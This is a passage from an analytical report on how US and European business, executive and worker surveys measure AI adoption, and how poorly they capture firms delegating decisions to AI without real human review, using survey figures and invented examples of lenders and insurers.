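Job losses were rarer still, with 2% of AI-using firms reporting that AI had reduced employment, close to the 2.6% from two years earlier. But adoption had risen from about 5% to 18%, so the share of all firms with AI-related job losses rose from roughly 0.13% to 0.36%. Much of that increase may come from the second supplement's broader wording, which brought in firms that would have answered no to the first. The two supplements are therefore a poor measure of change over time, even for the question that changed least.

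### The regressions on performance and headcount

Bonney and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate how one answer varies with another among firms that are alike in other measured respects. A simplified equation for job losses would be:

J = b₀ + b₁F + b₂I + b₃W + controls + error

Here J is 1 if the firm reported that AI had reduced employment and 0 otherwise. F is the number of functions in which the firm used AI, and W is the number of tasks for which its workers used it. I stands for operational investment, such as training staff, buying cloud storage or developing new workflows. The controls would be firm characteristics such as size and sector.

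Bonney and colleagues found that firms with AI in more functions, and firms that had invested more, were more likely to report a fall in employment. The number of tasks for which workers used AI had no significant link to job losses once the regression accounted for functions and investment, though there could be a small effect that the survey could not detect.

All three kinds of AI use went with better commercial performance.

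These regressions show only that the survey answers are correlated. It is plausible, but not established, that AI displaces people when a company builds it into a function and not when staff use it as a personal assistant. If so, the number of functions would also be worth watching as an early sign of delegation. But a thriving company has more money to spend on AI, so performance may drive adoption. A company that is already losing staff may buy AI to cover the gaps. Good managers may both adopt AI early and run profitable firms, and controls cannot remove the influence of something the survey does not measure.

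The survey's reliance on respondents' judgment adds to the doubt. BTOS asks each business to rate its own performance from "excellent" to "poor", and an optimistic respondent may rate both sales and AI too favorably. The employment question is even harder to answer because respondents have to guess how many people the firm would have employed without AI. About 117,000 businesses replied, 18% of them used AI, and only 2% of those reported a fall in employment, which comes to roughly 420 firms. The survey counts these firms equally, whether they cut one job or a thousand.

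Repeated answers from the same firms would at least show whether AI use or job losses came first. One round of the supplement cannot.

### Does replacing a task mean delegating a decision?

Of the supplement's questions, the one about tasks "previously done by an employee" looks most like a measure of delegation, because a decision may have passed to AI if AI now does what a person used to do. But a firm can replace a task without delegating a decision, or the reverse.

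A hypothetical letting agency used to pay an assistant to read tenants' applications and summarise them for the manager, but now AI writes the summaries. The manager still reads every application and sometimes disagrees with the AI about who would make a good tenant. The agency should tick "perform a task previously done by an employee", even though it has not delegated any decisions about tenants to AI.

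Suppose a lender has four loan officers who decide on small loans. It buys an AI system that recommends approval or refusal, and all four officers keep their jobs. At first they study each file. A year later they accept the recommendation within ten seconds, without opening the file. This is nominal review, so the lender has delegated its loan decisions. But because the officers still formally do the task, the lender would naturally answer that AI will "supplement or enhance" it. If the lender uses AI for nothing else, it would be among the 66% of users that only augment tasks, the figure people are most likely to find reassuring.

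The lender could also have delegated the decisions to AI without involving its officers, which would not count as replacing an employee's task. If it had launched instant loans at a shop's checkout, with AI deciding from the first day, no employee would ever have done the task, and the right answer would be "introduce a new task". If AI had taken over from an older scoring program, the lender should answer yes to the question about existing software.

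To judge the question as a proxy for delegation, we would need to know how often it misses firms that have delegated important decisions to AI and how often it flags firms that haven't. As an invented example, suppose that 300 of 1,000 AI-using firms say AI has replaced an employee's task, and that 60 of those 300 and 90 of the other 700 have delegated an important decision. The question would then identify 60 of the 150 delegating firms, or 40%, and only 20% of the firms it flagged would be delegating. If the 90 doubled to 180 a year later because more firms reviewed AI decisions only nominally, the number of delegating firms would rise by 60%, but the number reporting a replaced task would still be 300. Getting real figures would require visiting a sample of firms and examining how they make decisions.

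Asking whether AI replaced a small, moderate or large number of tasks doesn't show how many decisions a firm delegated, because tasks vary so much in size. An online shop that hands over only refund decisions might answer "a small number" while its AI settles 5,000 claims a day, and a shop that hands over twenty minor office chores might answer "a large number". The questionnaire doesn't define the three answers numerically, so a firm with eight employees and one with 8,000 probably apply different standards. The 71% of task-replacing firms that replaced only a small number of tasks could therefore still have delegated many decisions.

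Firms may also forget how work used to be done. A lender that handed its loan decisions to AI in 2024 might still say in 2026 that AI performs a task employees once did. It might equally say no, because nothing has changed in the last six months and nobody remembers doing the work by hand. If many firms answer no for these reasons, the reported share could fall as delegation becomes normal.

The question still has some value because the employee who does a task is usually best placed to notice a bad result, so removing the employee often removes a check. A sharp rise in firms replacing a large number of tasks would be a good reason to ask who checks the AI's work, though a flat figure would offer little reassurance.

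### What "AI in strategy" means

Among companies that use AI, 45% use it in strategy and business development. This figure could easily be misread as showing that AI runs nearly half of these companies, because strategy includes decisions about which markets to enter, which rivals to buy and which branches to close. These are close to the major corporate decisions that Kulveit and colleagues proposed to track.

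But a firm that answers "yes" for strategy reports only that it used AI somewhere in that function. A bakery owner who asks a chatbot for ideas about a second shop should answer yes, though the bakery is only on step 1 of the ladder. So should a retail chain on step 2, whose directors debate an AI system's ranking of its stores by expected profit, and a chain that has delegated the decision and closes whichever stores an AI system selects. Most American firms are small and each firm counts equally in the 45%, so uses like the bakery's probably account for much of it.

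Lower-ranked functions may matter more. An AI system in human resources can reject thousands of applicants in a month, and each rejection is too minor for a director to notice. A company makes few strategic decisions, and several senior people usually argue about each one. A count of functions doesn't capture this difference. A firm with AI in six functions looks more advanced than one with AI in a single function, even if the first uses it only to draft documents and the second lets it decide whom to hire.

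### The 2026 proposal

The Bureau now wants to repeat the supplement and make some of its questions permanent. It needs permission from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that approves federal questionnaires. The Bureau's request appeared in the Federal Register on September 9, 2026, as document 2026-18304, which Census State Data Centers (2026) shared on Mastodon that day. The 30-day public comment period ended in early October. OMB does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

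Learn Laws summarises the Bureau's plan to run the supplement again with minor changes and move three AI questions into the core questionnaire. These questions cover the use of generative AI, AI's effect on the total number of employees and, in a new question, its effect on new employees. The Bureau is also looking for a way to publish supplement results more than once a year, though less often than every two weeks.

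This would be a clear improvement for anyone studying jobs. The Bureau has so far measured AI's effect on headcount in only two winters, while a core question would produce a figure every two weeks. The same firms would answer repeatedly, so researchers could see whether AI use came before a fall in employment. The question about new employees could identify firms that shrink by not replacing people who leave, which a respondent may not think of as a job loss caused by AI.

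As Learn Laws describes them, none of the three questions is about decisions. Both before and after its officers stop reading the files, the invented lender could truthfully report that it uses generative AI and that its headcount and hiring have not changed. The question about replaced tasks is not among the three, so even that weak proxy would still be collected only in the occasional supplement. If the Bureau repeats the supplement under the current rules on terminology, it will have to ask whether "Super Intelligence" performed the task, which would add another possible series break.

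Another weakness, though an easy one to fix, is that the Bureau plans to put the three questions only to businesses that report using AI, to save respondents' time. In the supplement, the Bureau asked every firm about employees' use of generative AI, including firms that said they used no AI in any function. Under the new plan, if the owner of a recruitment agency says the business does not use AI, the Bureau will not ask about staff who paste applicants' CVs into a chatbot and interview the people it picks.

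## Eurostat's annual survey of enterprises

Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union (EU), measures AI use once a year, much less often than the US Census Bureau, but in more detail. National statistical offices use nearly identical questionnaires to ask firms with ten or more employees about their information and communication technologies (ICT) and online sales. A firm counts as an AI user if it reports using at least one of eight technologies. Two of these are closer to delegating decisions to AI than anything in the core BTOS question.

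### The latest results

The latest EU-wide rate is 20.0%, for 2025. Eurostat usually publishes in December and had not released the 2026 rate by the start of the month, but several countries had already announced their own 2026 figures.

| Country | 2025 | 2026 | Growth in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 42% | 59% | 40% |
| Finland | 38% | 55% | 45% |
| Germany | 26% | 37% | 42% |
| Latvia | 12.2% | 18.5% | 52% |

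The Danish figures come from a newspaper report, B.T.'s *Danske virksomheder bruger i stigende grad kunstig intelligens* (2026). The others come from releases by the national statistics offices: Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026), Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) for Germany, and Centrālā statistikas pārvalde's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026) for Latvia.

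The four countries started from very different levels, yet adoption grew by 40% to 52% in each. If adoption grew at the same pace across the whole EU, the EU's 2026 rate would be about 28% to 30%. Four countries are a small sample, but they include the EU's largest economy.

The EU adoption rate barely rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2023, then reached 13.5% in 2024, according to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat*, a news report on the 2025 release. The flat period is the nearest equivalent to the quiet weeks used to set CDC's influenza baseline. But it consists of only two readings, and they measure adoption, so they don't give a baseline for delegation.

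Denmark had the highest AI adoption rate in 2025, at 42%. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that the lowest rates were in Romania (5.2%), Poland (8.4%) and Bulgaria (8.5%).

As with BTOS, the national rates mostly reflect small firms. In Latvia, 62.9% of large firms used AI in 2026, compared with 28.8% of medium-sized firms and 15.3% of small ones.

In Finland, 96% of firms in the publishing and ICT services sector used AI in spring 2026, so the sector's adoption rate is already close to the level at which it stops being informative.

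### Who takes part, and who doesn't

Each round has its own EU regulation, which lists the variables that national offices must or may collect. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1310* (2025) sets these for 2026. That round covers manufacturing, utilities, construction, trade, transport, hotels and restaurants, publishing, telecommunications and IT, property, professional services and business support. It leaves out farming, mining, public administration, education, health care and the arts. Countries can choose whether to include firms with fewer than ten employees.

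Some financial activities were optional in the survey from 2011 to 2013, and the survey dropped them from 2014, according to Eurostat's description of its methods. The 2026 rules let countries include finance and insurance. Countries that do must add two examples to the questionnaire, credit scoring and a "robo-advisor" that plans investments.

Statistics Norway's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026) includes both examples, which implies that Norway, a non-EU participant, covers finance. Ireland's version, the Central Statistics Office's *Survey on ICT Usage and E-commerce in Enterprises 2026* (2026), includes neither.

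The option disappears again in 2027 under the European Commission's *Reglamento de Ejecución (UE) 2026/1566 de la Comisión* (2026). The EU-wide figures will then exclude banks, insurers, and the public bodies that decide on benefits and visas. BTOS also omits public administration, but it covers finance and health care.

Leaving out the smallest firms may affect the adoption rate less than one would expect. In the American data for autumn 2026, firms with one to four employees used AI about as much as those with 10 to 49. The omission is more serious for measuring delegation, since a recruitment agency with six employees could use AI to screen 50,000 applicants a year and still be too small for the survey.

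The survey has an advantage over BTOS in who answers it. Eurostat's *ICT-ENT 2021*, the model questionnaire for that year, asks for a decision maker with major responsibility for ICT, such as the ICT manager. This person is more likely than a randomly chosen manager to know about a scoring model in another department, but may not know whether its users read the files before accepting its score.

Participation is also less of a problem where the law requires it. CSO describes the Irish survey as statutory, so firms must reply by law, whereas BTOS is voluntary.

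### The AI questions

Norway's English questionnaire seems to follow the EU model closely, since it still contains the model's instructions for national offices to add local examples. It describes AI as systems that use data, for example "to make predictions, recommendations, or decisions, with varying levels of autonomy". None of the later questions cover how autonomous a firm's systems are.

The main question is "Does your enterprise use any of the following Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies?" Firms answer yes or no for each of the eight technologies below. The percentages are EU rates for 2025. Text analysis, image generation and language generation were the three most common, so the rates for the last four are at most 8.8%.

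| AI technologies for ... | EU firms, 2025 |
|---|---|
| "performing analysis of written language" | 11.8% |
| "converting spoken language into machine-readable format" | 7.2% |
| "generating written, spoken language or programming codes" | 8.8% |
| "generating pictures, videos, sound/audio" | 9.5% |
| "identifying objects or persons based on images or videos" | At most 8.8% |
| "Machine learning (e.g. deep learning) for data analysis" | At most 8.8% |
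| "automating different workflows or assisting in decision making" | At most 8.8% |
| "enabling physical movement of machines via autonomous decisions based on observation of surroundings" | At most 8.8% |

Asking about eight technologies probably identifies more AI users than asking a single question about AI. A firm that transcribes its meetings automatically might not think of this as AI until it reads the item on speech. In spring 2025 the EU rate was 20%, while BTOS put American adoption at about 10% later that year. These figures don't show that European firms were twice as likely to use AI, because BTOS was then still using its narrower first wording.

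Firms that use AI may also have to say what they use it for. The questionnaire has seven purposes, each with examples.

| Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|
| Marketing or sales | Customer profiling, price optimisation, chatbots |
| Production or service processes | Finding defects, predictive maintenance |
| Business administration or management | Drafting documents, forecasting, screening job candidates |
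| Logistics | Planning routes, sorting parcels |
| ICT security | Detecting cyber-attacks, recognising users' faces |
| Accounting, controlling or finance management | Processing invoices, analysing data for financial decisions |
| Research, development or innovation | Developing a new product |

The questions about what firms use AI for are optional for national offices in 2026 but become compulsory in 2027, so from then on there should be figures for every EU country. But the category that matters most, "business administration processes or management", is too broad, since a firm that uses a chatbot to draft letters and a firm that uses AI to reject job applicants would both answer yes to it. The American supplement is better here because it separates human resources from administration.

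Firms that use none of the eight technologies but have considered using AI are asked to choose among eight reasons for not using it: cost, a lack of expertise, incompatible equipment or software, poor data, privacy, unclear legal consequences, ethical considerations, and AI not being useful to them. Concerns about legal liability or ethics could also lead a firm that uses AI to keep a person in charge of decisions, but AI users aren't asked this question. For example, a recruitment agency that writes adverts with AI but won't let it reject candidates, for fear of being sued, can't report that reluctance in the survey.

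### The two items nearest to delegation

The item on workflows and decisions combines two different practices with an "or". AI that assists in decision making belongs on step 1 or 2 of the ladder, while AI that automates a workflow could be anywhere from step 3 to step 5. Automating a workflow may also involve no real decision. The questionnaire's example is robotic process automation, software that does routine computer work such as copying figures from invoices into an accounts program.

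Suppose 100 firms report using AI. In the first year, 80 use it only to advise their staff and 20 let it act alone. A year later, 40 use it only for advice and 60 let it act alone. The number of firms that let AI act alone has tripled, but the published rate hasn't changed because the same 100 firms still report using AI. The rate could even fall while delegation rises, if a few firms that used AI only for advice stopped using it.

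Short labels for the item tend to drop one half of it, which makes it easy to misread. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, studied adoption across Europe from 2021 to 2025 and found that image recognition and "AI-based process automation" had the strongest links with labour productivity. The second category closely resembles Eurostat's item. If the two correspond, some of the firms behind the result may have used AI only to inform decisions, without automating anything. The finding would still be relevant if it held for automation alone, because a firm that saw its competitors gain from automating would have a reason to follow. However, it is a correlation, and productive firms may just be able to afford more software.

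The item on machines describes delegation much more clearly. A warehouse robot that steers round a fallen box acts without anyone reviewing the decision first, which puts it on step 4 or 5. But most such decisions are trivial. A hotel with a cleaning robot that finds its own way round the furniture could answer yes, as could a haulage company with driverless lorries. The item also misses every decision that doesn't move a machine. An enterprise would have to report software that rejects a tenant or cuts a worker's shifts under the items on workflows or machine learning, which don't distinguish it from software that gives advice.

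Both items are therefore useful mainly as rough upper limits on delegation. No more than 8.8% of EU firms reported automated workflows or AI-assisted decisions in 2025, so even if all of them had delegated something, they would have been a small minority. The limit is already rising. According to Tilastokeskus' *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026), the Finnish version of the national release, the third most common technology in Finland reached 29% of firms in 2026. The limit for the workflow item there is therefore now 29%.

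### Changes to the list of technologies

A firm counts as a user if it answers yes for any one technology, so adding a technology to the survey can raise the adoption rate even if no firm changes what it does. This may have happened in 2025 with image generation. The Brussels Times reports that text analysis grew fastest that year, by 4.9 percentage points, followed by language generation, by 3.4. Image generation was at 9.5%. If it had been in the 2024 survey and grown by less than 3.4 points, its 2024 figure would have been above 6%, close to the 6.9% for text analysis. It is more likely that the item was new in 2025 and had no earlier figure.

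Without image generation on the list, the 2025 rate would be between 11.8%, the share of firms that used text analysis, and the published 20.0%. On an unchanged list, the change from 13.5% in 2024 could therefore have been anything from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 6.5. The true figure is probably close to the top of this range, since most firms that make pictures with AI presumably also use it for text, and text analysis alone grew by 70%.

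Eurostat could settle the question by recalculating the 2025 rate without the new item, because it has a separate answer for each technology. The Census Bureau could not do this when it changed its single question in November 2025. The recalculated rate might still be imperfect, because firms that generated images in 2024 may have reported them under another heading. But asking about each technology separately makes a survey much easier to correct, so a panel on delegation should also ask separate questions.

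The list stays the same in 2027, so rates for 2026 and 2027 should be comparable for the economy as a whole. Comparing sectors over time will be harder because the 2026 round uses a new version of the EU's industrial classification, for which Statistics Finland has started a separate table. An analyst who sees a jump in one sector between 2025 and 2026 will first have to check whether the sector still contains the same firms.

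### What countries have added

The 2021 model questionnaire allows countries to add questions, and Finland has used this to ask whether firms have documented any instructions, practices or procedures for using AI. In 2026, 27% of Finnish firms had done so, about half the share that used AI. Statistics Finland treats documentation as a sign of how mature a firm's use of AI is, and found that use was much more common than documentation in every sector and size class.

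Written instructions are some evidence that managers have thought about AI, but their content matters more. A firm whose rules require an employee to read every application would answer yes, and so would a firm whose rules set out when the AI can reject applicants on its own.

The Commission has included a similar question in the 2027 list, but it is optional. It has also removed the only question in the 2026 list about checking AI's results. In that question, countries could ask firms that process personal data with AI whether they had "any measures to check the results generated by AI technologies for possible biases". The suggested measures were statistical, such as comparing several models or examining the training data, so a firm could answer yes even if it took them only once a year and nobody reviewed individual cases. Still, the question showed that countries can use an official survey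 to ask firms how they supervise AI.

The 2026 and 2027 rules contain no question about AI agents or about whether a person checks AI's output before it takes effect. A firm that gives an agent access to its email and bank account would presumably report it under workflows, as would a firm that has used invoice software for ten years. The Commission adopted the 2027 list in July 2026. On the same timetable, a new compulsory question could appear in the 2028 round at the earliest, with EU-wide results at the end of that year. A national office could add its own question sooner.

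Asking firms who makes the decisions is feasible. A Eurobarometer poll for the Commission did so in 2026, and only 2% of firms reported fully automating decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

### One reading a year

At the 2024–25 pace, adoption rises by 6.5 percentage points between one annual reading and the next. If it instead grows by the same proportion each year, each rise is larger than the last, and a rate of 20.0% becomes 29.6% after a year.

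The delay before publication adds to this. Finnish firms answer in spring, and national offices had until October 5 to send their 2026 data to Eurostat. National results come out in the autumn and EU-wide ones at the end of the year, according to Statistics Austria's *ICT usage in enterprises*. If other countries also collect their answers in spring, a change that began in June 2025 would first show up in EU figures in December 2026, 18 months later. Adoption would by then have risen by about ten points:

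6.5 × 18/12 = 9.75

Human checking could even break down completely in that time. If the breakdown took two years, like the loss of checks in the first section's invented example, an annual survey with the right question would record it in two or three readings, which is enough to confirm a trend but late for a warning. BTOS would produce about 50 readings over the same period, but it doesn't include the right question.

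The survey's main strength is that it allows comparison between countries, although their questionnaires differ. Norwegian firms must answer yes or no for every technology, while Irish firms tick those that apply, a format that usually produces fewer positive answers. Ireland also gives "data mining" as its example of text analysis, where Norway gives "text mining". Any effect of these differences is small compared with the gap in reported AI use between Denmark and Romania.

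Because the figures are comparable, a country whose firms adopt AI early can serve as an early warning for others. Denmark had passed Germany's 2026 rate by spring 2025, so German firms are more than a year behind Danish ones. B.T. also reported the Danish results on September 15, ten weeks before Germany published its own and about three months before EU-wide figures normally appear. If delegation follows adoption, Danish firms should be among the first in Europe to let AI act without checks. But a country's laws and its firms' habits of supervision could matter more than how early those firms adopted AI. A Danish survey question about human checks would help to find out, and a few years of answers would show whether other countries follow.

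## Surveys of executives and workers

In late 2025, BTOS put AI adoption at about 18% of American firms, while 41% of American workers said they used generative AI for their jobs and a survey of executives gave an adoption rate of 78%. Allen, writing for the Federal Reserve, compared the three figures. They measure different things, so all three could be roughly right. But part of the gap may come from respondents who don't know what happens elsewhere in their firm, which would be a serious problem for a panel on delegation.

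| | BTOS | Real-Time Population Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by | Census Bureau | Academic and Federal Reserve economists | Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta |
| Who answers | Anyone at the firm | Adults aged 18–64 | Senior executives |
| Responses | About 20,000 a fortnight | 5,000–6,000 a quarter | 1,032 in November 2025 |
| Question | Use of AI "in any of its business functions" | "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" | Which of seven kinds of AI the firm uses |
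| Period | Last two weeks | Now | Now |
| Rate | 18% of firms | 41% of workers | 78% of firms, weighted by employment |

### From 18% to 78%

The 78% is an employment-weighted rate, so it estimates the share of workers whose employer uses AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56.2% of the workforce, and they use AI the most. Allen thinks the gap probably comes mainly from such differences in what the surveys sample and count.

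The executive survey's adoption rate is 78%, 60 points above the 18% in that winter's BTOS supplement. The Census Bureau's data suggest that employment weighting explains only about a quarter of this gap, since it raises the BTOS rate by 14 points, to 32%. Without weights, the executive survey's rate falls to 69.4%. Even that rate doesn't represent typical firms, because 27.4% of the firms in the sample have 250 or more employees.

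The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes much of the executives' higher adoption rate to weighting. But *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), the longer paper behind it by the same economists, calls the effect of weighting modest.

The definition of AI matters more for the comparison with workers. The executive survey includes robots, self-driving vehicles, machine learning and "other", while the worker survey covers only generative AI. If we count only firms that generate text with language models, the adoption rate in the executive survey drops from 78% to 54%. Most of the remaining gap could come from employment weights, which also count employees who never use AI.

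A list of technologies also jogs people's memories. In the first BTOS supplement, 8.8% of firms ticked at least one of 18 AI technologies, while only 5.0% said yes to the ordinary question. The supplement covered six months instead of two weeks, which may have contributed. Raising the employment-weighted 32% in the same proportion gives

32% × 8.8 / 5.0 ≈ 56%

This is probably too high, because the Bureau has since broadened its ordinary question, but it still leaves a 22-point gap between BTOS and the executives' responses.

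The St. Louis Fed economists estimated the effect of wording differently, using Eurostat's survey. Across Europe, about five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it to produce goods or services. In early 2025, 7% of American firms used AI in production, and the European ratio implies that 34% used it for any purpose. BTOS measured only 17% when it first covered all business functions that November.

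Part of that difference comes from firm size, because Eurostat excludes firms with fewer than ten employees. Excluding them from the American data too lowers the projection to 30.0% and raises the BTOS rate to 19.4%. Together these adjustments close over a third of the gap, though Bick and colleagues consider them small. The projection is also sensitive to the figure it starts from. By October 2025, the share of firms using AI in production had reached 10%, and the same method would project 45% from that share.

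The reference period seems to matter less. In the worker survey, 40.7% used generative AI for their jobs, and 35.2% had done so in the previous week, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. A two-week limit would exclude fewer workers than a one-week limit, and it should affect firms even less, because a firm needs only one recent user to answer yes.

The remaining difference is who answers the surveys. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) report the 78% in *Firm Data on AI*, a study of four countries, and argue that senior executives are well placed to know about AI in their firms. About 10% to 11% of BTOS respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025. Even if all of them worked for firms that used AI, the BTOS rate would be only 29%.

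In Germany, Eurostat's adoption rate for 2025 was 26%, but the executives' rate was 65%. Eurostat asks for a manager responsible for ICT, who ought to know whether the firm uses AI, so Bick and colleagues doubt that ignorance explains the gap. The two surveys were also nearly a year apart, and Eurostat's German rate had reached 37% by 2026, so growth could account for up to 11 of the 39 points.

Bick and colleagues suggest that question order may be another cause, because the executives reported how often they personally used AI just before answering for their firm. An executive who has just reported using a chatbot may be more likely to say that the firm uses AI. Allen adds that senior managers may feel pressure to present AI as part of a drive for efficiency. Nobody has measured how large either effect is.

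### Nearly 6,000 executives

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked the same questions of standing panels of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Central banks run three of the panels. The American and British panels recruit executives by telephone, verify their identities and do not pay them. Paid surveys of hard-to-reach groups like executives can attract many impostors.

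Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, with national rates ranging from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. Only the Australian rate counts every firm equally, so the 69% is closer to a share of employees than a share of firms. Text generation was the most common use, at 41%. In Britain, where executives had answered the same question in early 2025, adoption rose from 61% to 71% in about nine months.

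The executives themselves used AI for about 1.5 hours a week. They had chosen from four ranges, and the researchers assigned a number of hours to each:

| Answer | Share of executives | Assumed hours |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 28% | 0 |
| Up to 1 hour | 41% | 0.5 |
| 1 to 5 hours | 24% | 3 |
| More than 5 hours | 7% | 7.5 |

The average depends heavily on the last row. If the heaviest users spent 15 hours a week with AI instead of 7.5, the average would be about two hours. The survey could not detect an increase from six hours a week to 30, which might be the most important change to know about.

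About nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's employment or sales per employee over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to lower employment by 0.7% and raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. These answers suggest that AI had not yet transformed most companies, but they are weak evidence about delegation, because a firm can delegate decisions to AI and keep all its staff.

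### What workers add

Surveys of workers cover how often people use AI, for how long and for which tasks. In November 2025, only 12% of American workers had used generative AI every day of the previous week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share who used it at all for work had reached 45% by May 2026. Average weekly hours per user had stayed flat since late 2024, but new users may use it less, so the average could hide an increase among people who started earlier.

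*Mind the Gap* estimates that Americans spent 5.2% of working hours using generative AI in early 2026. Since 43% of workers used it, that comes to about 12% of the average user's working hours, or nearly five hours in a 40-hour week. The share of working hours was about half as large in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands, and less than a third as large in Germany, France and Italy. The estimate counts anyone who uses AI for more than four hours a day as using it for exactly four, so it misses growth in use among the heaviest users.

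The questions about tasks are the most original part. The researchers first find out a worker's occupation, then show the worker its ten most important tasks from a government database. The worker marks which tasks are part of the job and which of those AI regularly helps with. The answers give an adoption rate for each task among the people who do it.

The results show use that is "widespread but shallow". In about 40% of tasks, more than a fifth of workers use AI, but no task has a rate above 70%. The highest, 61.3%, is for reading documents to gather technical information. A few occupations also differ sharply from what researchers would expect from ratings of how much a language model could speed up their work:

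| Occupation | Workers using AI | Predicted from the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 34.4% | 61.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |

Bick and colleagues suggest that compliance rules, confidential data and weak technical skills limit clerical workers' use of AI. That is plausible, but some low rates of use could be a warning sign that AI has taken over decisions clerks used to make. If an insurer's software settles simple claims before a clerk sees them, the clerk may use no AI. The survey cannot distinguish that insurer from one that has never bought AI.

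### Are hours a better proxy than adoption?

Hours and tasks have an obvious advantage over adoption, which is that they can keep rising after everyone has said yes. The number of tasks also bears on *u*, the share of decisions that involve AI. But people spend time with AI when they take part in the work, and delegation often means that they stop. Consider an invented insurer that decides 1,000 claims a week:

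| Year | What the claims handlers do | Weekly hours with AI | Claims delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Study 200 claims with AI, three minutes each | 10 | 0% |
| 2 | Study all 1,000 with AI, three minutes each | 50 | 0% |
| 3 | Approve all 1,000 AI decisions, 30 seconds each, without opening the files | 8.3 | 100% |
| 4 | Nothing, because AI settles every claim | 0 | 100% |

The hours handlers spend using the software rise fivefold while the insurer delegates nothing, then fall when it delegates everything. An alarm triggered by rising hours would go off in the second year and stop in the third. An alarm triggered by falling hours would work better here, but it would also go off if the handlers got bored with the software and went back to working without it.

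The time spent on each case is more informative, because it falls from three minutes to 30 seconds just as the review becomes nominal. None of these surveys measures it, because they record total time but not the number of decisions it covered.

AI agents make total hours of AI use even harder to interpret. The American employee survey in *Firm Data on AI* measures how much time people spent "actively using" generative AI. Someone who gives an agent a task in the evening and accepts the result the next morning might report five minutes, even if the agent worked for hours.

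Intensity is therefore a better measure of how far AI has spread through people's work, but not of how much they have handed over to it. It is most useful early on, when people are still doing the work with AI. A steep fall in hours of AI use at a firm whose AI system handles as many cases as before would be worth investigating.

### Who can know

An executive may not know that a recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot, and the recruiter may not know that the firm's application system has already rejected 400 of the 440 candidates. Neither could fully describe how the firm chooses whom to interview. The worker surveys present their rates as lower limits, because people report only the AI they are aware of.

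There is good evidence that firms' answers miss some of their workers' AI use. In the second BTOS supplement, firms whose employees used AI for work accounted for 41% of employment. About the same share of workers say they use generative AI themselves. Both figures could be exact only if every employee of those firms used it and nobody else did. The worker survey also includes public employees, so the two surveys don't cover quite the same people, but many users very likely work for firms that reported no use.

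*Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 10,000 employees in Germany in the second half of 2024. Of those surveyed, 64% used AI tools and 20% used them frequently. Only about a third of users said that their employer had introduced their main tool. Firm surveys find that 10% to 25% of German establishments have adopted AI. Employers may know about tools they did not introduce, so not all use of such tools is hidden. Estimates also depend on the definition of AI. *Mind the Gap*, which asks only about generative AI, found that at most 36% of German workers used it in early 2026.

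The St. Louis Fed economists attribute most of the apparent disconnect between firms and workers to the first BTOS wording. Across the five EU countries in their worker survey, worker and firm adoption have a correlation of 0.99, and worker rates are only about four percentage points higher on average in the countries they compare. But national averages can match even if individual firms answer incorrectly. To find out what managers and employees each know, researchers would have to survey both groups in the same firms at the same time. The German survey links employees to their establishments, but the matching survey of employers dates from 2021 and did not focus on AI.

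Managers and workers also disagree about how AI affects decision-making. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, a study of German companies, found that works councils, which represent employees, feared that AI would somewhat reduce employees' freedom to make decisions, while managers saw hardly any change. Each side has an interest in its answer, and the works councils were reporting a fear rather than something they had observed, but a panel that asked only managers would have missed this concern.

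Workers may be better sources on decisions about themselves. Arntz and colleagues found that employees whose employer had introduced the AI tool they use reported more AI-based supervision. A warehouse worker knows whether anyone can explain or change next week's shifts, even without knowing how the scheduling software works.

A more basic problem is that a survey of workers covers only tasks that people still do. Once an insurer has delegated all its small claims to AI, nobody there does that task, and it drops out of the adoption rate. If the only remaining handlers work at insurers where people still examine every claim, the survey will show careful human involvement while the industry as a whole is abandoning it.

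### Executive surveys against the five tests

Executives' answers about the technologies their firms use help estimate *a*, the share of decisions made in firms that use AI. Because the answers are weighted by employment, they are a better guide to *a* than the national BTOS rate. The questions do not cover what happens between AI's output and its effect.

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed extra capacity, either for standardised tasks or for complex ones. Managers given complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring someone. They also rated human oversight as more important, but only by 0.15 points. This suggests looking for delegation in standardised work first. However, managers who rate oversight as important in an imagined case may work in departments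 where nobody has time for it.

The American and British panels check respondents' identities, so their information about who is answering is unusually reliable. Other surveys have less control over who responds. Rost and Stephany's questionnaire goes to chief executives by post, but in an earlier round about 7% of respondents had no management role.

Yotzov and colleagues published their results in February 2026, soon after they finished collecting responses in January. They planned to ask the AI questions twice a year, which is too seldom to give early warning of a change that might take six months. Executives on the panels already receive surveys every month or quarter, so the AI questions could be asked more often without recruiting anyone new.

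The samples are too small to track adoption reliably in the sectors where change may come first. A sector that made up one in 20 American respondents would have about 50 firms, and an adoption rate of 50% would have a standard error of seven percentage points. The panels also miss government agencies because they cover businesses.

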